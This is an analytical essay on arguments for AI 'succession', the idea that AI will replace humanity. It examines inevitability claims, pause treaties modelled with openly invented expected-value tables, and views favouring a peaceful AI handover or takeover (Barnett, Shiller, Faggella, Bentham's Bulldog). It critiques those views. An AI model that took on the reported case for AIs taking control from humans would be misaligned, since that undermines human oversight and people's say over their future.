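The founders have a decent answer: they are recruiting people to change the date. They use the word "accelerate" in their advertisement and write elsewhere in the essay that barriers will only delay the inevitable. These claims are consistent, because people can affect when and how something happens even if they can't prevent it. Marx wrote similarly, in the preface to *Capital*, that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten the birth pangs.

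If engineers can hasten the revolution by joining, they can also delay it by refusing, and governments can delay it by regulating. This undercuts the claim that our only real choice is between hastening the revolution and waiting for others to start it. Delay is a third choice, and the founders have already said it may be possible.

Recruits who can affect only the timing of automation also need a reason to think sooner is better, and its inevitability isn't one. The founders do give a reason for haste when they argue that automation could bring medical cures to billions of people alive today. If true, that is a serious consideration, but it would be just as good a reason if automation were completely avoidable. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, finds no evidence or argument for the founders' claim that the automated world would be good, although he calls himself more of a technodeterminist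 than most people. The claim of inevitability may instead let recruits feel blameless, but Drago argues that they are still responsible for their choices, whatever the incentives.

Timing can also affect whether succession happens at all. Drago traces the present investment boom to the release of ChatGPT, which he says most people at OpenAI didn't expect to succeed. If a different decision had given the world another twenty years, and researchers had used that time to learn how to keep very capable AI systems under human direction, the same machines might have arrived without humans losing control. Mechanize's founders are writing about the automation of jobs, so they can perhaps treat delay as affecting only when automation happens. An advocate of the prudential argument also has to show that nothing people did with the extra time would prevent succession.

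Other advocates care more about how succession happens than when. Totschnig wants humanity to avoid a war with AGI, and Sutton warns about what might follow if people treat AI systems as inferiors. The prudential argument relies on a similar idea, since its third step is that succession goes better for people who have welcomed it. An advocate can therefore say without contradiction that persuasion matters because it affects how the successors will treat us.

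Advocates who say that succession is inevitable but that human choices can greatly affect how it happens have to explain why those choices couldn't also prevent it. Often the work that would improve succession would also make it avoidable. If engineers could reliably make a superintelligence kind to humans, for example, they could presumably also make it willing to leave humans in charge. Delaying succession and making the successor gentler both require some control over what gets built. The more control an advocate thinks people have, the harder it is to believe that they have none over whether succession occurs.

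A writer might also reply that her essay is too small to matter. She may write to console her readers, or because she enjoys being right, and expect succession to go ahead whether or not anyone agrees with her. That is also consistent, and most writers who think they have little influence are correct. But the benefit she promises depends on many people welcoming the machines. If only a few thousand do and everyone else resists, there will still be a fight. Her advice makes sense only if large numbers of people could follow it, and those same people could choose to resist instead.

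Plekhanov's arithmetic also applies here. If one engineer leaves, a company can hire another who is just as good, so *b* equals *a*, but it can't replace all of its engineers at once if everyone else who could do the work has also refused. What a single engineer should do when the others won't leave is a separate question.

So this third complaint can refute "it will happen whatever we do" only if persuasion affects whether succession happens. If persuasion affects only the date or the terms, a narrow form of the premise survives, but people still have good reason to work for a later date and better terms. The complaint does not refute "it will happen" in either case.

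### Whether warnings of doom are fatalistic too

Successionists can make the same objection to their critics. People who warn that AI will destroy humanity also describe an enormously powerful technology approaching, and they too might be spreading despair or speeding up the race to build it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev charge several camps with fatalism. They compare three manifestos and find that all of them treat the future as largely fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would probably wipe us out, the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on the harm that AI does to marginalised people now. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic".

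Yet by its own account, MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments intervene, and it wants an international "off switch" for AI development. DAIR likewise expects AI to entrench inequality unless people organise against it. Both groups claim that action would make a great difference, whereas a fatalist believes it would make none, so their warnings are not fatalistic.

A better objection, from Oldenburg and Papyshev, is that MIRI offers only one way out. A politician who accepts that catastrophe is certain without a worldwide halt, and who gives such a halt a 2 per cent chance, will put the chance of catastrophe at 98 per cent or more. He may well stop trying, which is the opposite of what MIRI wanted. A warning that included several partial remedies might leave him with more to do. MIRI could reply that if there really is only one way out, it would be dishonest to invent others. The disagreement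 would then be about AI rather than fatalism.

There is little evidence that such warnings have discouraged anyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each camp, and they say they don't explain how these ideas reach policymakers.

The accusation that warnings helped to start the race is better supported. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, mentions that Sam Altman thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is probably the best-known person to warn that superintelligence would kill everyone. In 2023 Altman credited him with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it.

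Fisher and Severini observe that the question of whether AGI would transform society comes before the question of whether it would help or harm. People who warn about superintelligence and people who sell it therefore both have to persuade their audience first that it would be transformative. A listener may accept that the technology would be immensely powerful, pay less attention to the danger, and start a company to build it. Another may take the danger seriously and decide to build it before someone less careful does.

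As the head of an AI company, Altman has an interest in saying that his fiercest critic helped create the industry. Companies also had plenty of commercial reasons to race. Even if he is right, it follows only that the warnings backfired by leading some people to speed up, not that "we will lose control unless we stop" is false or fatalistic.

Some warnings do leave out the "unless". The claim that AI will kill us all whatever we do is the same kind of claim as the inevitability premise, and it needs the same kind of evidence that serious resistance would fail.

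## Whether people may treat their own expected failure as a fact

Much of the evidence that serious resistance would fail is about people. Governments don't trust one another, companies don't want to stop, and nobody can speak for humanity as a whole. But these same people hear the prudential argument, and some of them have much more influence than others over whether succession happens. A shopkeeper in Lisbon can treat China's AI policy more or less as a fact outside her control, but the Chinese government can't, because it makes the policy.

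### Better for each, worse for all

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) studied reasoning that benefits each person who uses it but leaves them all worse off when they all use it. His simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. If both confess, each gets ten years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Whatever the other does, a suspect saves himself two years by confessing. So both confess and serve ten years when they could have served two. An observer could safely have predicted this, so the long sentences are inevitable in Cohen's sense, because they result from what rational people choose.

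Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if everyone is certain to do worse by its standards when all follow it successfully than when nobody does. One example is the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. Each fisherman in an overfished sea does better by catching more, but if they all do this, hardly any fish are left. Each soldier is safer if he runs away, but more soldiers die if they all run.

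Parfit doesn't think these cases refute the self-interest theory. Each prisoner did the best he could for himself, and the other man's confession hurt him. The theory succeeds as an account of what one person has reason to do, but fails as an account of how we should all act. Parfit says that purely selfish people who had to choose a code of conduct for schools to teach would do best to vote for some version of morality.

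The prudential argument is also about all of us, since it concludes that welcoming AI successors is better for *us*. But its premise is most convincing for one person acting alone, like the man with a single sandbag.

Parfit shows that even advocates who want only what is best for humanity can end up with a worse outcome than they could have reached together. Imagine two governments that care only about humanity's future. If one is racing to build superintelligence, the other may do most good by racing as well, since the less careful of the two might otherwise win. Each is doing the right thing given what the other is doing, although it would be better if both paused. This is an assurance problem between altruists. Parfit says that in such cases the shared moral aim doesn't direct people away from the best outcome, but it fails to direct them towards it. He thinks that no plausible morality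 could be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson (2024) disagrees in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*.

Parfit also doubts the common claim that the nuclear arms race was a true prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side's choice affects the other's. The United States and the Soviet Union could see each other's deployed weapons and faced similar decisions repeatedly, so restraint by one might have led to restraint by the other later. He says much the same about corporations when there are only a few. A commuter who takes the bus, by contrast, has almost no effect on whether thousands of other people drive.

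Only a few developers build the most powerful AI systems, so they are more like the superpowers than like commuters. But Parfit makes a partial exception for secret research, because each side may have to choose before it knows what the other has chosen. Much AI development is secret research, so whether one developer's restraint will encourage the others depends heavily on whether they can see it.

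### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes a person expects to fail through no one's fault but his own. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, describe an editor who asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The professor is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing would prevent him from doing so. That would be the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor will find a less expert reviewer who will do a passable job.

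Holly Smith had published the original version in 1978, about a student whose job prospects depend on the professor's comments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the two main answers. Actualists judge an act by what would actually happen if the person did it, including what he would freely do afterwards, so they think the professor should decline. Possibilists think he should do whatever belongs to the best course of action he can take over his life. Since he can accept and write the review, they think he should accept.

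The main objection to possibilism is that someone who follows only half of its advice may cause a disaster. If the professor accepts, as possibilists say he should, but then fails to write, the worst outcome follows. Possibilists would still say he should have accepted, however terrible that outcome was. Christopher Woodard gives an example that involves only prudence. A woman who is afraid of flying would be best off buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but if she buys the ticket, she won't board. It seems silly to tell her to buy it.

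Possibilists answer that she also has a conditional duty not to buy the ticket if she won't board. They can also agree that a friend should advise the professor to decline, even though he ought to accept. Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

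Actualism has the opposite fault of excusing people because of their own vices. The professor escapes a duty only because he is unreliable. In an extreme example from the Stanford entry, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualists have to say he should kill one person today.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think that the professor ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write. This looks like a contradiction, since he can't do both. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they reply that he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write the review. If he did say yes and write it, that reason would disappear, and he would have done everything he ought. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains that, in their view, the answer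 depends on whether we compare saying yes with saying no or compare whole courses of action. That may be good logic, but it isn't much help to a professor who has to answer the editor now.

Some philosophers, called securitists, ask instead what the reviewer can make sure of now. If a firm decision today would be enough to get the review written, then writing it is one of his present options, and he should accept. If no resolution he could make today would last until the deadline, he should decline.

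### A pause that people expect governments to break

Governments might be able to keep a pause in AI development but still be likely to break it. The earlier values were 100 for a human future, 60 for succession that people welcomed and 40 for succession after failed resistance, with 2 subtracted for the burden of resisting. If the chance of succession is 40 per cent when governments keep a pause and 90 per cent otherwise, a pause that they keep is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 100 − 2, or 74.

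| What the governments do | Chance of succession | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a pause and keep it | 40% | 74 |
| Don't sign | 90% | 64 |
| Sign a pause and break it | 90% | 44 |

If the governments would certainly break the pause, actualists would tell them not to sign, because not signing is worth 64 and signing and then breaking the pause is worth only 44. Possibilists would tell them to sign, because they could sign and keep the pause, which is worth 74.

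Philosophers usually discuss such cases as though there were a definite fact about what the person would do, although *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think the future is open. For a pause, we can only estimate chances. With these values, signing is better than not signing if the chance that governments will keep the pause is above two thirds.

Advocates of the prudential argument reason like actualists, because they start from what humanity would do rather than what it could do. Actualism is a respectable position, but even if it is right, it implies only that governments shouldn't sign a pause they would break. Similarly, the professor who declines to review a book doesn't conclude that nobody should review it.

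Actualists also have to consider every option, including a better treaty. If the governments have a 50 per cent chance of keeping a pause without inspectors, signing is worth 59, less than the 64 from not signing. If inspectors raise that chance to 80 per cent, signing is worth 68. The professor could likewise make the review more likely by giving the editor £500 to keep if it never arrives.

The parallel fails in some ways because humanity is many agents. When the professor says that he wouldn't write the review, he is admitting his own fault. A government that expects others to cheat may be honest itself, in which case it isn't using its own vice as an excuse, as it would be if it refused to sign because it would cheat. A pause also doesn't have to collapse when one member cheats, since the others may be able to continue without that member and penalise it.

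Future officials may also be different people from present ones. The man who puts off the review is the same man who accepted it, but a president who signs a pause may lose the next election to someone who campaigned against it. She can't decide what her successor will do, so his conduct is partly a circumstance she faces. She can make it harder for him to leave, for instance by getting the legislature to ratify the treaty and setting up an inspectorate that publishes its findings. The 1987 missile treaty outlasted both governments that signed it by more than 25 years, although a later American president withdrew from it.

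Finally, the professor has presumably failed to write reviews for years. Governments have no such record with AI pauses because they have never tried one, so anyone who is certain that they would break a pause is relying on analogies.

### Deciding and predicting

Berislav Marušić questions whether people should forecast their own failures. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he argues that when something is up to us, we should decide whether to do it rather than predict whether we will.

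He explained this in an interview with Marshall, *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, using the example of a marathon that allots its places by lottery. Suppose you have an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80 per cent chance of running. You have to treat these two uncertainties differently, even though a bookmaker would offer the same odds on each. You can make your decision to run conditional on getting a place, but not on whether you will run, because that is what you are deciding.

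In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) treats something as up to you if you could fail at it only by ceasing to try. By this test, quitting smoking is up to you but getting into Yale Law School isn't, because you could do your best and still lose to stronger applicants. Most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often as many as eight to ten, so a doctor should expect any one attempt to fail. But Marušić thinks that a smoker with good enough reasons to quit should believe he will succeed, against the evidence, because otherwise he hasn't seriously decided to quit. If he uses the statistics to settle whether he will quit, he shows something like what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, the denial of one's own freedom.

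Marušić wants people to use the evidence to judge how difficult something will be and how to prepare for it. He admits that ignoring it would be stupid. Someone who knows that many people drop out of marathons, for example, should train hard and perhaps join a running group.

Marušić and Schwenkler's *Agency and Evidence* also separates good reasons for abandoning a decision from temptations to do so. An injured ankle on race day gives the runner a reason not to run, but wanting to stay in bed doesn't. She can therefore make her decision conditional on having a sound ankle, but not on still feeling like running. A treaty could use the same distinction by letting a government leave the pause if inspectors caught a rival cheating, but not because the government wanted its lead back.

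It is hard to accept that anyone should believe something against the evidence. A gambler considering an expensive clinic needs to know how likely he is to fail without it, not just that quitting is hard. Governments deciding how much to spend on inspectors also need an honest estimate of how often states, including their own, break such promises. Nobody could apply the two-thirds threshold without that estimate. But a more modest version of Marušić's view survives this objection. A person may estimate the chance that he will give up, and take precautions, but he can't present giving up as an obstacle outside his control.

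Stopping the AI race isn't up to the United States alone by Marušić's test, because it could try its best and still fail if China carried on. He notices the same difficulty with marriage, where a man who promises to spend his life with his wife may fail because she leaves him. He answers that when a couple make their vows, both understand that this possibility is irrelevant. Rival governments can't trust each other that much, but inspectors could partly replace trust. A pause would then fail mainly if one of the governments stopped trying to keep it.

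### A researcher, a chief executive and two governments

Suppose the United States and China have drafted the pause with inspectors. If they sign, they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, so the chance of succession is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90, or 50 per cent. If they don't sign, the chance is 90 per cent. Observers give the two governments a 10 per cent chance of signing, so they put the overall chance of succession at 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

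A junior researcher at an AI company hears that the chance of succession is 86 per cent and wonders whether to resign and campaign for the treaty. Suppose that would raise the chance of a signature by 1 in 100,000, which is probably generous. The chance of succession would then fall from 86 per cent to 85.9996 per cent. When she says that succession will happen anyway, she is very nearly right about her own influence, because what two governments and several companies do is almost fixed from her position.

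Parfit would still think she shouldn't dismiss it. He counts a very small chance of a very large benefit, and a reduction of 1 in 250,000 for each of 8.3 billion people is equivalent, in expectation, to sparing about 33,000 people. He also thinks people should ask whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, as her work on the system might, and not only whether the act itself will harm anyone. On the other hand, the company may replace her within weeks with someone who worries less, and she might do more good by staying and working on inspection methods. Her own sacrifice also matters more in the comparison because her influence is so small, but none of this gives her a reason to welcome succession.

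The head of a leading company has more choices. If he stops alone, his rivals will carry on, so "it will happen anyway" is a fair answer to people who demand that. But he could also promise to stop if his rivals do, open his data centres to inspectors before anyone requires it, and tell both governments that the pause is workable. If this raised the chance of a signature from 10 to 25 per cent, the chance of succession would fall to 80 per cent. With so few rivals, what he does may also change what they do. And if his company is one of five in the race, he is helping to drive it and can't describe it as something that is simply happening to him.

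The two governments can't use the 86 per cent figure to decide whether to sign, because it is based on the assumption that they probably won't. They have to compare 90 per cent with 50 per cent.

| Who is deciding | Chance of succession if they do nothing | Chance if they act | Gain in value from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 86% | 85.9996% | 0.00004 |
| Head of a leading company | 86% | 80% | 0.6 |
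| Two governments jointly | 90% | 50% | 4 |

The last column uses the earlier values of 68 for signing this pause and 64 for not signing. It leaves out what the researcher or the chief executive would personally give up. All three gains are positive because signing is worth more than not signing, and each party can make signing more likely. The claim that "it will happen anyway" bears mainly on how much each party can achieve, and it becomes a worse excuse as the party's share of control grows.

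Even the two governments can't reduce the chance of succession to zero. A third country might build the system, somebody might hide a data centre, or a later leader might abandon the treaty. The governments are right to count these risks as facts about their situation. If the risks made succession nearly as likely with the pause as without it, the governments would have a good reason not to sign that didn't depend on their own weakness of will.

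An advocate could object that "two governments jointly" isn't a real agent. Neither government can sign for the other, and until they reach an agreement, each is more like the chief executive, facing a rival whose decision it can influence but not make. An American official in Washington may therefore be making a reasonable forecast when he says China would never accept inspectors. But when he is negotiating with Chinese officials, he can ask them what it would take for China to accept.

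## Preparing for successors without assuming they are inevitable

Some people who plan for AI successors don't think they are inevitable, and their planning isn't obviously defeatist. Some of them would want successors even if a treaty could reliably prevent them. Others want the treaty but also want to be ready in case it fails.

### Peaceful takeover and earlier cures

Matthew Barnett's case for speeding up AI is based on the benefits he expects for people, including medical breakthroughs that would save billions of lives. He objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but thinks a peaceful transfer through law and trade would probably be good, or at worst neutral.

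One reader asked Barnett about a takeover that broke no laws. For example, AIs might buy up farmland and use it for something else until many people couldn't feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad, whether AIs or humans caused it. He doesn't expect it, because he thinks automation will create enough wealth for everyone to live on dividends, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives, or jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human.

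There could well be enough for everyone, but most of these incomes depend on owning something or on somebody else's goodwill. People whose work nobody needs have little to bargain with if that goodwill ends. Another reader argued that military value matters more than work. This reader claimed that the powerful began to treat ordinary people well only when firearms made mass armies worth having, and will stop once AI weapons replace soldiers. Kulveit doubted that violence is a special source of power, since a rich state can hire mercenaries. If either is right, even a lawful transfer of power could leave people at the mercy of whoever received it.

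Barnett thinks that a violent AI takeover is unlikely, that pausing wouldn't make it much less likely, and that even if it did, the lives saved by faster progress would justify the risk. Only the claim that pausing wouldn't help much resembles the inevitability premise, and his case doesn't depend on it. He has even estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, which he regarded as a danger.

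*AI pause will likely backfire* has a similar structure. It argues that a global pause is unlikely to achieve what its supporters want, and that even a successful one would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. The worry about tyranny would remain even if a pause were easy to arrange.

These arguments have to be weighed against the dangers of going ahead. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously to Barnett, that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing everybody by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by more than about 7 points.

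Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a long delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the usual argument for delay as treating the losses to people alive today as negligible compared with the loss of everyone who might come after them. But a utilitarian, who cares about total welfare and not about who has it, might also count the welfare of the AIs that replaced us, in which case human extinction would not mean the loss of all future welfare.

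Delay might also do less harm than Barnett fears. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes preventing the development of uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI, which could include tools for medical research. Amodei (2026), who shares Barnett's hopes, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But he still wants to slow AI development so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He and Barnett disagree mainly about how big those risks are and how much extra time would reduce them.

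### Creatures made to order

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) depends even less on inevitability. Shiller's case for engineering our own extinction starts from the principle that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so without sacrificing much by comparison. He thinks we may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, including creatures whose lives would be better than ours.

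Shiller addresses this argument to people who have a choice, since there would be no point in telling us to engineer succession if it were going to happen whatever we did. His reasoning may even support restraint for now, because nobody can yet give an AI whatever traits they like. Alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, so a company trying to build Shiller's happy creatures might end up with something else.

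A critic of Shiller has to dispute his values or his view of AI minds. AIs that can't feel anything can't have better lives than ours, and even if AIs can feel, one might still deny that extinction is a small loss, especially to people who want grandchildren. *Why I am not a successionist* compares two histories of the chimpanzee. In one, chimps slowly evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The essay argues that being someone's descendant is very different from being their replacement, and it favours our own descendants even if total welfare would be lower.

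Most people probably feel the same way about the llamas. But the example won't persuade someone who feels no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the AIs of that time. Evidence about treaties and chips won't persuade them either, and it's hard to see what other argument would.

### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcast host, sets a standard that a successor would have to meet. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to produce a mind so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it decide life's future in humanity's place. He held a symposium on the idea, according to a press report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He has also written that such a mind would have more moral value than all of humanity.

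This standard is a reason for restraint. Hardly anyone would gladly let today's AI systems decide the future of life, so someone who wants only a worthy successor should oppose building a powerful but unworthy one. They could support the treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, which would halt the development of superintelligence until it could proceed without catastrophic risks. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, with inspections because the members wouldn't trust one another.

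Faggella has at least made room for discussion of restraint. His podcast includes a series on how to govern AGI. The Trajectory's *AI Cooperation and Competition Between the US and China* is an interview with Mike Brown, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and The Trajectory's *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race* is an interview with Connor Leahy. The interviews don't settle whether Faggella himself would back a pause, since he can invite Leahy without agreeing with him. But someone who hopes for a successor some day can still vote for a treaty that delays it, and Faggella's standard gives him a good reason to back a pause and no reason to refuse.

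The standard is weak because it's hard to tell what would meet it. Faggella calls the thing that makes a successor valuable "potentia". One critic objects that whatever people name as the ultimate good, maximising it gives an absurd result. If the good is complexity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a thing, then random noise is best. If it is entropy, the ideal universe is a thin cloud of gas, and if it is the opposite of entropy, the ideal universe is motionless and at absolute zero. The critic says Faggella avoids this problem only by inventing a word whose maximum nobody can work out.

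The same critic imagines a man who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. He will promise more of everything you say you like about the forest, but you may have left out what mattered. A reader replied that forests can be improved, for example with redwood-sized trees that have natural handholds for climbing, plenty of moose and wolves that never attack anyone, and no mosquitoes. That does sound better, at least to people who already like forests. The reply shows that change can be good by our own standards, which is very different from letting a successor choose the standards.

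Another reader defended Faggella, offering what they admitted was only a personal interpretation. On this interpretation, potentia means life growing richer and more complex in a way that respects individual people. The question is then what sort of process should shape the future, without assuming that AIs will replace humanity. The reader wants people to think for a long time before they decide. This view is attractive and would fit well with a pause, but it fits less well with Faggella's own account of his symposium, which he said was about "posthuman transition" and not about AGI that serves humanity forever.

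In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) criticises the view, which he used to hold. He separates the claims that machines could, should and will replace us, and accepts only that they could. He thinks replacement would be right only if humanity were inferior, unworthy of preservation and beyond redemption, and he asks who is entitled to say so. This is a little unfair to Faggella, who could think that humans deserve to survive and that somebody wiser should be in charge. But Shapiro is right that superiority alone doesn't entitle anyone to take over. His argument that nobody would invest in humanity's replacement is less convincing, since, as he admits, people could also hand over control bit by bit without meaning to.

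### A plan in case restraint fails

*Why I am not a successionist* opposes AI successors, but agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy one. This is conditional preparation, which means planning for the failure of restraint while still pursuing it. Such a plan might include giving AI systems good values, deciding what property they could own, or agreeing which decisions humans should keep for as long as possible. People can work on restraint and preparation at the same time. In its chapter on improving the future, Forethought's *Better Futures* includes slowing the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress that might follow once AIs improve themselves) alongside AI rights and value alignment.

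Planning for a failed pause may weaken the effort to achieve one. A minister who has an acceptable fallback may push less hard for a pause, and the two compete for the same money and the same few experts. Publishing the fallback plans may also convince other governments that the government expects the pause to fail. This matters in an assurance problem, where each government is willing to pause only if it expects the others to.

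Another worry is that preparing for restraint to fail may amount to preparing for a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that once superintelligence exists, the alternatives to letting AIs take charge are either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligence.

The usual reply is that a likely disaster is worth insuring against, just as ships carry lifeboats even though their captains try to avoid icebergs. Whether this reasoning works for AI depends on how likely succession is and how much effort preparation would divert from restraint. As before, let a human future be worth 100 and succession after failed restraint be worth 40. Suppose preparation would raise the 40 to 50, ignoring the resources it would use.

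| Chance of succession without a plan | Value without a plan | Value with a plan, if people try just as hard to prevent succession | The plan does harm if it raises the chance of succession above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 95 | 12% |
| 50% | 70 | 75 | 60% |
| 90% | 46 | 55 | No chance is high enough |

If succession is unlikely, even a slight drop in effort on restraint cancels the plan's benefit. If it is 90 per cent likely, the plan would be worth having even if everyone then gave up on restraint, though it would be better if they didn't. So someone who wrongly believes that succession is almost certain will see little harm in a plan that reduces effort on restraint, when it may do a great deal of harm.

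It also matters who draws up the plan. Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing control to AIs, and that the share is higher inside AI companies. This is one observer's impression, not a survey, and people who favour a handover needn't want humans to die out. But someone who hopes for a handover is badly placed to judge when restraint has failed, because they have a motive to conclude that it has.

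Asking people what they want may not help. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently denied favouring a handover when Williams (2026) wrote *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, but Williams thinks Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise.

### Three tests

What people do is easier to check than what they hope for. Three questions help to separate preparation from defeatism:

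1. Does the plan state the conditions under which people would use it?
2. Does it take money, staff or political support away from restraint?
3. Would its authors drop it, or at least scale it down, if restraint became likelier?

A useful condition is one that outsiders can check, such as inspectors reporting that two members have left a treaty, rather than "when the time comes." Budgets, job advertisements and lobbying records can help answer the question about resources. For the last question, outsiders can watch what the planners do after good news. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, for instance, people with a genuine contingency plan had a reason to put more effort into restraint.

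The case for a handover made by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, does very well on conditions. The pseudonymous author, who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, lists six things to look for before giving AIs most of the important decisions:

- strong evidence that they aren't scheming
- a talent for philosophy, which one could check by surveying professional philosophers
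- a willingness to keep revising their values
- stable preferences
- far greater intelligence than ours
- a good record with less important decisions, such as running a company

However, these conditions concern whether the AIs are ready, not whether restraint has failed. The essay does worse on resources, because it says readers should be somewhat worried about short-term actions to prevent a handover, since these make it less likely that one will ever happen. Good news about restraint wouldn't change the plan, because Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make most of the big decisions for a different reason: they could be more virtuous than people, cleverer and quicker to respond in a crisis.

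So the essay isn't a contingency plan, but it isn't defeatist either, since it makes the value argument and adds safeguards without ever arguing that resistance is hopeless. A plan can fail the third test because its author has given up on restraint or wants the successors anyway, so one also has to ask why it failed. People who disagree with the essay can still use its safeguards to point out each time an AI system fails one of them.

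The laboratory employee Teslo met, who was resigned to AI rule, is a clearer case. He named no condition, because he spoke as if restraint had already failed, and he spends his working hours building the system. Since he would prefer a different outcome, he ought to be glad of any sign that people could prevent AI rule. But Teslo published her essay in November 2026, three weeks after moving to San Francisco, so he was apparently speaking after Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all publicly supported a slower pace. If he had noticed, it hadn't changed his mind. His remark as reported is defeatist, though he may do more for safety than he mentioned in conversation.

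### Some successor, or whichever one comes

Kulveit uses the term "motte-and-bailey" for the successionists' habit of defending the modest claim that some succession may one day be good, and then relying on the sweeping claim that whatever succession comes by default is good. The term comes from a type of castle whose defenders live in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and run to a strong tower (the motte) when attacked.

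A reader thought Kulveit had conceded too much by allowing that future humans might want to hand over to AI successors. The reader objected that successionists would say this was all they had meant, and that people in the far future might want almost anything. But Kulveit allows only that a much wiser humanity might choose a handover after long reflection. He thinks that would be very different from drifting into one through competition that nobody controls.

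Most of the arguments for successors support only the modest claim. Shiller's creatures have traits that people chose for them, Faggella's successor has to be worthy, and Bentham's Bulldog worries that profit-seeking AIs with no clear moral aims might take over most of the world's resources. Barnett comes closest to the sweeping claim, because he wants to speed up AI development now. But even he objects to a takeover by force, and he relies on a forecast that one won't happen.

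Suppose a human future would be worth 100, and that of every five successors we might get by default, one would be worth 110 and the other four 20 each. The modest claim is then true, because one successor would be better than a human future. But the average successor would be worth only 38, so the sweeping claim is false. Someone who hopes for the good successor has good reason to want a treaty that could keep out the other four.
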